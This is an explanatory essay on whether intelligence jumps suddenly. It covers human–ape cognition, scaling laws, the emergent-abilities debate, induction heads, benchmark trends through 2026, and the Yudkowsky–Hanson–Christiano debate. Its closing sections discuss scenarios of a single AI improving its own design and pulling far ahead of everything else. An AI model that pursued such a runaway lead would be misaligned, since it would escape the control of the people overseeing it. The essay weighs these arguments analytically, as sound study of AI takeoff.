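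One chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart after 324 trials, which is some evidence that meaningful sequences are easier. But no chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials, and too few finished the version without a causal connection to allow a comparison. The results were clearer for people, who did better when the sequence had a causal connection with the reward. Without one, children found the task hard until the age of 10 or 11. Differences in trial counts therefore depend on familiarity with arbitrary tests as well as on capacity. This weakens some of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence but supports their view that people and apes differ in degree.

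### A brain three times the size

Most of humanity's effect on the world came long after the brain stopped growing. Skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains of roughly modern size, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. So a threefold difference in neurons, which seems too small to explain why people have cities and spacecraft and chimpanzees do not, need not be the whole explanation.

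Carved signs suggest that the necessary abilities were also old. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers of that time could carry about as much information as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform writing, which are only about 5,500 years old. Nobody knows what the marks meant, so this is evidence only of how much information they could have carried.

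The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the delay to culture. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he thinks human brilliance comes more from communities that share information across generations than from individual intelligence. In a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues that fits this view, two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well on social tasks, which included learning from others.

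A slight improvement in learning from others could greatly increase the number of skills a culture accumulates. If each generation forgets 3% of its skills and invents new ones equal to 2%, the total shrinks to less than 2% of its original size after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. If better teaching cuts forgetting to 1%, the total grows more than fiftyfold in the same time. Culture can therefore have a sharp threshold, where gains overtake losses, even if the minds that produce it improve only slightly.

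Penn and colleagues object that culture and language cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals gain so little from them. Apes raised among people and trained for years with symbols never mastered grammar. Human thought also survives severe damage to language. One man who could no longer produce or understand sentences still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other minds. But language might have shaped his brain as he grew up. Deaf children who have invented sign languages with complex grammar are better evidence that people contribute something they did not learn from others.

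The psychologist Gary Lupyan gives symbols a larger role. In *Taking symbols for granted?* (2008), he asked whether symbols might produce the gap that Penn's group attributes to a new mechanism. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models become systematic. Before training, a model's handling of "Mary loves John" does not enable it to handle "John loves Mary", but it acquires this ability from exposure to language. That makes a special inborn mechanism look less necessary, though the models learn from far more language than any child hears, and human minds had to create language in the first place.

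Culture best explains why the effect on the world was so much larger than the difference in brains. It does not explain what first allowed people to accumulate so much culture. That could have been a new mechanism for handling relations, greater capacity, or small changes in several abilities.

### From chimpanzees to machines

Some writers on AI use this history to predict sudden gains in machines. The argument is roughly this:

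1. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design.
2. People can nevertheless do vastly more.
3. So a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous increase in what it can do.
4. Improvements to machines could have the same effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human ancestors did not need ever greater increases in brain size, or ever longer periods of evolution, for each further gain in ability. He therefore saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns to better brains, and he expects machines to pass through the human range quickly.

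Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejects the last premise in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science or technology. When conditions began to favour skills that support culture, those skills could improve very fast, because evolution had not selected for them until then. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can. Christiano therefore expects a somewhat worse version of any powerful system to exist first, and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

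Yudkowsky's side could answer that developers do not train directly for every ability they want. Language models learn mainly to predict text and pick up other skills as by-products, so a neglected skill might still improve suddenly. This is most plausible for abilities that nobody measures or sells, because developers have strong reasons to notice useful abilities early and improve them.

The second premise also confuses what one person can do with what a civilisation can do. If culture accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the history is much weaker evidence of how ability rises with the size of a mind. A person without any culture would be a fairer comparison with a chimpanzee, and such a person could not build a spacecraft either. A language model learns from the human written record, so it has much of that culture from the start and cannot gain it again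 by crossing a threshold.

Machines might still repeat the human pattern by accumulating knowledge. A person takes years to pass on a skill, but engineers can copy a trained network in minutes. If AI systems began adding discoveries to a shared stock faster than they lost them, their combined ability could grow quickly even if each system was little better than the last. The analogy supports this prediction only if machines are not yet accumulating discoveries this way and a small improvement would be enough to start them.

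## Whether abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow

Chimpanzees and people differ in many ways besides brain size. AI developers can isolate the effect of size more cleanly, because they can train nearly identical models at many sizes and give them all the same tests. As language models grow, their average error falls along a smooth curve, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

### Scaling laws

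A language model gives a probability to every token, which is a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p was 1 and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which include its connection weights, to reduce the average loss.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when data is plentiful, the loss follows a power law, proportional to 1/N⁰·⁰⁷⁶, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. They saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before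 the loss reaches zero.

The formula that most researchers now use therefore includes a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis of DeepMind's experiments, estimates that E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data has a loss of about 2.53. Multiplying both numbers by 70 takes about 4,900 times as much computing and reduces the loss to about 1.97. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 8% to 14%, and it would be only 16% with unlimited parameters and data.

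Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that more computing power for initial training still makes models more capable, but that it is hard to predict whether progress will stay as fast. Several groups have recently tested how well scaling laws predict larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a related formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. For models of particle collisions, the predictions in *Predict before you train* (2026) were within 1% for all five later models, which were trained with up to 113 times as much computing as any used for the fit.

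The choice of formula matters when the gap is large. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor mispredicted the loss of larger models on one language test by 22% on average. Adding the floor cut the error to about 6%.

The smooth curve also describes only well-trained models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as how quickly the parameters change. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

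### Fifty steps in a row

A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee that abilities improve smoothly. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas a particular task may require a long series of correct steps. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The chance of completing the task is then the accuracy per step raised to the power of 50:

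| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 50 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% |

On a 50-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds only 4.5 correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of getting every step right from about 0.5% to about 60%. A small test would exaggerate the change. If researchers gave the weaker model 100 such tasks, it would have about a 60% chance of failing them all, and they might conclude that it had no ability.

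Both ways of scoring are legitimate. Counting correct steps is the better way to track a model's progress, but the last column matters to someone who needs the whole task done. A model that can correct its own mistakes would do better than the table suggests.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples where models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size. These are four of them:

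| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. But Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and about three times as many parameters.

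The size at which a model acquires an ability can depend on its training data. Wei and colleagues expected that better data would let smaller models acquire the same abilities, and LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on more and better data, has since outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU. The tested sizes were also far apart. PaLM's improvement on word meanings came between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and it might look gradual if someone tested several sizes in between.

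Wei and colleagues recognised that all-or-nothing scoring could hide steady progress. On six of the tasks, small models gave higher probabilities to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers thought scoring could not be the whole explanation, partly because abilities also seemed to emerge on tasks where the model only has to choose among a few options.

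In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps result from how answers are scored. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, ability seemed to jump. When they counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one, the same answers improved steadily with model size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when every digit had to be right.

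Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of sudden abilities. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of score, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. For Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps in multiple-choice tests disappeared when they scored the models using the probability given to each option. They could also make image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

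This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps came from the scoring, but it doesn't show that all of them did, since Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore most of the other models. One of their measures can also give a steady climb a higher score than a jump, because it divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. A jump from 20% to 90% between two models scores 1, while a steady climb through 20%, 55% and 90% across three models scores 2.

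### Circuits that form suddenly

Some transitions remain sudden no matter how researchers score performance. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Giving partial credit can't remove that threshold. But the task is artificial and large language models have many layers, so the threshold alone does not explain the jumps reported in them.

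A more important example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Marta Kowalczyk" appears in a text and "Marta" appears again later, an induction head makes "Kowalczyk" more probable as the next word. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds the earlier token whose record matches the current token, and makes the token it finds more probable. This works even for names that never appeared in training.

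*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early on. In the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict what came next, and the loss curve had a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted with them. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, so other mechanisms may contribute.

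*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the transition more clearly in a small transformer. The model had to label an item using two labelled examples in its input. At first it learned only to guess between those two labels. Then, when the induction circuit formed, its loss suddenly dropped almost to zero and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Sudden improvement can also come long after a model seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple operations, such as arithmetic with remainders, with some of the entries left out. A network could memorise every entry it was given and still do no better than chance on the missing ones. If training continued long enough, its accuracy on the missing entries sometimes rose from chance to perfect. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

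Grokking depends heavily on the details of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training error and test error change with the overall size of a network's weights. They used this finding to produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on the kind of task where Power's group had found it. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) even found it in linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to data. So grokking is not a sign that a system has crossed a threshold into general intelligence.

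Grokking and the formation of induction heads are both jumps during the training of a single model. They don't show that a slightly larger model would be much more capable at the end of its training. That would happen only if the smaller model finished training without the new circuit and the larger one finished with it.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for thresholds in loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

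On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams by the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and the threshold remained.

This is good evidence against the view that scoring creates all such thresholds. But performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the graph has a bend rather than a step. One of the alternative scores, which measures the error in all the predicted probabilities, also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that this score can improve without any progress on the task, for instance if a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. The value of 2.2 applies only to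 their data and their way of dividing text into tokens.

### Identical models with different luck

A model starts training with random parameters and receives the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers usually train only one model of each size because large models are expensive, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

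At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that failed almost completely, although only their seeds differed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually. If this proportion is 40% at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. She could easily mistake this for a threshold between the two sizes.

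There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide the layer was. Once models had enough layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, though most runs did not succeed until models were much larger.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in two language tasks, with 80 runs for each condition:

- **Exam questions.** They replaced the last part of a model with 500 million parameters with random values, then retrained it on news articles and some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, one group of runs scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times as large reached that level in every run.
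- **English grammar.** Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer models followed the correct rule perfectly, but some consistently followed the wrong one and scored 0%.

The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so the scoring did not create them. But on the exam, the runs near 0% failed because they didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the split was mainly between runs that had learned the format and runs that hadn't. No one has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to find out whether its abilities depend on luck in the same way.

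*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these splits to the sudden formation of circuits. It examines the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned the attention patterns a task required.

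Many such jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve. If a model acquires 10,000 equally useful skills at different moments, each one contributes only a ten-thousandth of the total fall in loss. Induction heads are useful in so many kinds of text that their formation causes a visible bump in the curve, but most skills are too narrow to cause one.

### Predicting abilities before training

A model's abilities have proved much harder to predict than its loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve in a regular way with scale. Performance on some tasks jumps, and on others it gets worse, or gets worse and then recovers.

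One approach is to predict a model's loss and then estimate its abilities from that. Lourie and colleagues report 2025 work showing that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* similarly finds that loss on new text determines performance on other tasks, whether the training repeated the same documents or used paraphrases of them.

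But this works only if developers know how ability depends on loss in the range they care about. If all of Du's models had had a loss above 2.2, developers could have accurately forecast the next model's loss without knowing that it would start solving mathematical word problems. Training a small model specifically on a task can provide some warning. A 2024 study by Charlie Snell and others, mentioned by Zhao and colleagues, found that models show some abilities at a smaller size after such training.

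*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that real models frequently deviate from it. Companies train models on different data and use different methods to improve them afterwards, so models that used similar amounts of computing can differ widely in ability. The paper therefore estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of computing, rather than the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to extrapolate from records of earlier training runs. The paper still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as an unsolved problem.

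### Whether emergence is a testable claim

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims about scale. The first is that loss falls as a power law of computing, which anyone can test by training a larger model. They find this claim uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. The second is that new abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. In their view nothing could refute this claim, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can call any new ability emergent, and if a larger model gains none, they can expect one from the next model.

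This is a fair objection to treating a list of past surprises as a theory. It doesn't apply to more specific claims, such as the claim that a transformer with too few layers will fail a retrieval task, or that models trained on certain data will stay at chance on MMLU until their loss reaches 2.2. Experiments could have refuted both. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend that researchers use several kinds of score and publish exact predictions before they train a model.

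They also doubt that the tests measure what they are named for. People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, which is a reason to think the parts measure something in common. Language models' scores do not show the same pattern of correlations, so a model's "IQ" may mean very little. A sudden rise in such a score could be a real improvement on that test without being a jump in intelligence.

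### What is smooth and what is abrupt

Among well-trained models, average loss across all kinds of text changes most smoothly with size. Once a model is large enough to learn a particular skill at all, the chance that a training run will produce that skill also tends to rise gradually with size. But individual circuits can form abruptly, and a single run may either learn a rule or miss it completely. Success at a long task can rise steeply even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly, because many small improvements multiply together.

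For *general* ability to jump as models grow, many skills would have to improve at once. Induction heads are the closest example, since they help with almost any text that repeats a pattern. But they form early in training even in transformers with only two layers, so they can't explain a sudden difference between two large models. The threshold shared by Du's four tests is another possible example, but the tests cover only exam questions and mathematical word problems, and performance rose gradually past the threshold. These experiments are much better evidence for sudden gains in particular skills than for a single size at which a model becomes generally intelligent.

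## Whether machine capability has jumped over time

Even if no particular size makes a model generally intelligent, the best available AI could still improve suddenly if, for example, a company found a better training method or spent far more than anyone had before. A jump is an improvement much larger than the earlier trend would predict, so fast growth alone doesn't count. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year without any jump, because each doubling continues the same trend.

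### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous rate of progress would predict. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

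AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them. In 12 trends, there was at least one jump of a century or more that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these very large jumps. Some of the results are:

| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
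| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Error rate in a yearly contest | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | No jump of 10 years |

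*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual progress led to the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, they crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A measure can therefore jump because something else slowly improves past a threshold.

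On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump equal to a century or more of progress. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps.

The base rate is also hard to apply to AI, because ten years of progress is a much larger change in a field that moves this fast. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into one of about 131,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. A jump in AI could therefore be very important and still fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

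Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but AI progress since 2024 seems to fit the pattern.

### A faster trend since 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each test is using the results of models that took several of the tests. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

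Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

The change itself looks like a small jump. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September and 142.7 with o1 in December, a gain of 12.7 points in six months. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, this would have taken 19 months, so by AI Impacts' method the two releases put the index about 13 months ahead of that trend. The exact figure is uncertain because Epoch's range for o1 alone is nearly 3 points wide and the earlier rate depends on sparse data.

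Progress has been steadier since. In Epoch's table, which runs to the summer of 2026, each later record beat the previous one by about 3 points or less. In September, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5 from June. At the usual pace, a gain of that size would have taken about four months instead of three.

How straight the line looks depends partly on the scale Epoch chose. Stretching the top of the scale would make the same scores seem to accelerate. A very large jump between two neighbouring models would be harder to attribute to the choice of scale, but the table doesn't contain one.

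### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a task takes a human expert. It times experts on more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

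| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three to just over four months. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024, close to when growth in its own index sped up. The two records are not fully independent, because both include the same new models.

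METR regards horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Models with horizons of 60 and 600 hours would both pass nearly every task, so METR's tests could have missed a jump after the spring of 2026.

A related measure suggests that capability may have jumped recently. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests what models can do without a "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. A rough follow-up estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. If that is right, two to four years of progress at the earlier rate happened in less than five months. But the tests were too easy to measure Astra properly, and the plausible range goes down to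 8 minutes, which would be only about a year ahead of the trend.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI agent in a game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. The best AI score was 0.50% in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

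Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, while the other keeps it. Keeping that reasoning raised the same model's score by 37 points. OpenAI cites the higher score when it claims that Astra "saturates" the test. The lower score is the fair comparison with earlier models, and it is still a rise of 62 points in six months.

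The test probably exaggerates the change in ability because, as in other tasks with several steps, improvements at each step multiply together. Suppose, for illustration, an agent must succeed at five equally difficult steps, such as finding out what the controls do and guessing the goal. A success rate of 35% per step would give a score of about 0.5%, 79% would give about 31%, and 91% would give about 62%. Like the aeroplanes of 1919, models may have been improving for some time at skills the score did not yet reflect.

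Even so, going from 35% to 79% in four months would be very fast, so the models themselves must have improved a lot at this kind of task. They probably didn't improve as much at everything else. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index of intelligence tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs that index, found larger gains elsewhere. Astra scored 7 points higher on coding, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, and Astra took about half as long as Sol.

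Developers also had six months to prepare their models for this sort of game, and outsiders can't easily tell how much practice Astra had. With only six months of results, there is no established trend to compare the jump with. AI Impacts would not call such a jump robust. Still, the jump looks like a real and sudden gain in exploring unfamiliar, rule-bound environments, which is one important part of general intelligence.

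The releases of November 2026 have been less dramatic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists striking achievements, including solutions to two problems in black hole physics. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

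### Flawed and leaked tests

All these measures depend on tests, and some well-known tests have proved faulty. Landgrebe and Smith use this to attack the claim that rising scores show machines becoming generally intelligent. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For some problems, the code used to check answers rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

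Leaked answers inflate scores and can create a false jump when a new model trains on data that includes them. Tests that reject correct answers lower scores and can create a false plateau. The audit's figures imply that about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a model that hadn't seen the answers might have stalled a little above 80% however much it improved.

A harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that part of this gap comes from the new test's longer and harder tasks.

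Published scores can overstate a model's ability. In one study, commercial models could guess the wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting whether a model has already seen test questions is consistently reliable. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

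This evidence is a good reason to distrust a sudden rise on any one public test. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the whole record, because METR's tasks, Epoch's index and the unpublished environments of ARC-AGI-3 would all have to mislead in the same direction. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't provide a case against it. They also acknowledge that models keep improving on tests designed to prevent leaks, though more modestly.

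### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

A fairly smooth record so far does not guarantee a smooth future. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long expected a sudden leap, and debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and with Paul Christiano in 2021. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. General intelligence depends on a few deep insights, more than on a great many separate improvements.
2. A system that lacks one of these insights has little effect on the world, however close it is.
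3. A system that has them all can improve its own design, and each improvement helps it to find the next.
4. The gains stay with the project that gets there first.
5. So a single AI could go from unimpressive to far more capable than everything else in a very short time.

Hanson rejected the first premise. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small advances and that a mind needs an enormous amount of particular knowledge, so he admired Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense. Yudkowsky's view has held up better on that example, since Cyc never produced general abilities and a simple method, learning to predict text, produced many. But the method worked only with a vast amount of human writing and computing power, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

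Christiano mainly disputes the second premise, since he expects a slightly worse version of any powerful system to come first and to have a slightly smaller effect. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that crude early versions often change nothing. Inventors built poor motor vehicles for decades, and people kept their horses until the vehicles became good enough. Yudkowsky's defenders add that a government or company could suddenly spend far more than its rivals, as the United States did on the atomic bomb.

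The language models of the 2020s fit Christiano's picture better, because people paid for them while they were still unreliable. One pair of forecasts slightly favours Yudkowsky. In early 2022, he gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it less than 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. But Yudkowsky had also thought failure more likely, and a forecast about one competition is weak evidence about how the wider world will change.

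The gradual change that Christiano expects would still be fast. He predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3%. Hanson also noted that the economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and suggested that another such change could cut the doubling time to a month or less. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

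On the fourth premise, Hanson argued that firms buy, copy and share one another's advances, so the benefits spread. Epoch's table supports him so far. Since 2024 the record has passed between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about 5 points behind the best model, or roughly four months of progress at the current rate. A lead that small would matter much more if progress became much faster, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

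### AI that speeds up AI research

People have used computers to design better computers for decades without any one firm getting far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky expects a different result once AI can do the research itself. Christiano replies that weaker AI will speed up research first, so any acceleration should be gradual.

Two opposing effects determine whether the process sustains itself. Better AI makes research faster, but the remaining discoveries become harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability requires 50% more research than the one before but makes research 20% faster. Each doubling then takes 1.25 times as long as the last (1.5 divided by 1.2), and progress slows down. Swapping the two percentages makes each doubling take 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, any number of doublings would then fit within five years. In practice, something such as a shortage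 of chips or electricity would stop this, but AI's ability could increase greatly first.

AI companies' own figures show that AI now does much of their work. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Gradual improvement could produce this apparent jump, because the measure counts work only once Claude takes the lead in it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

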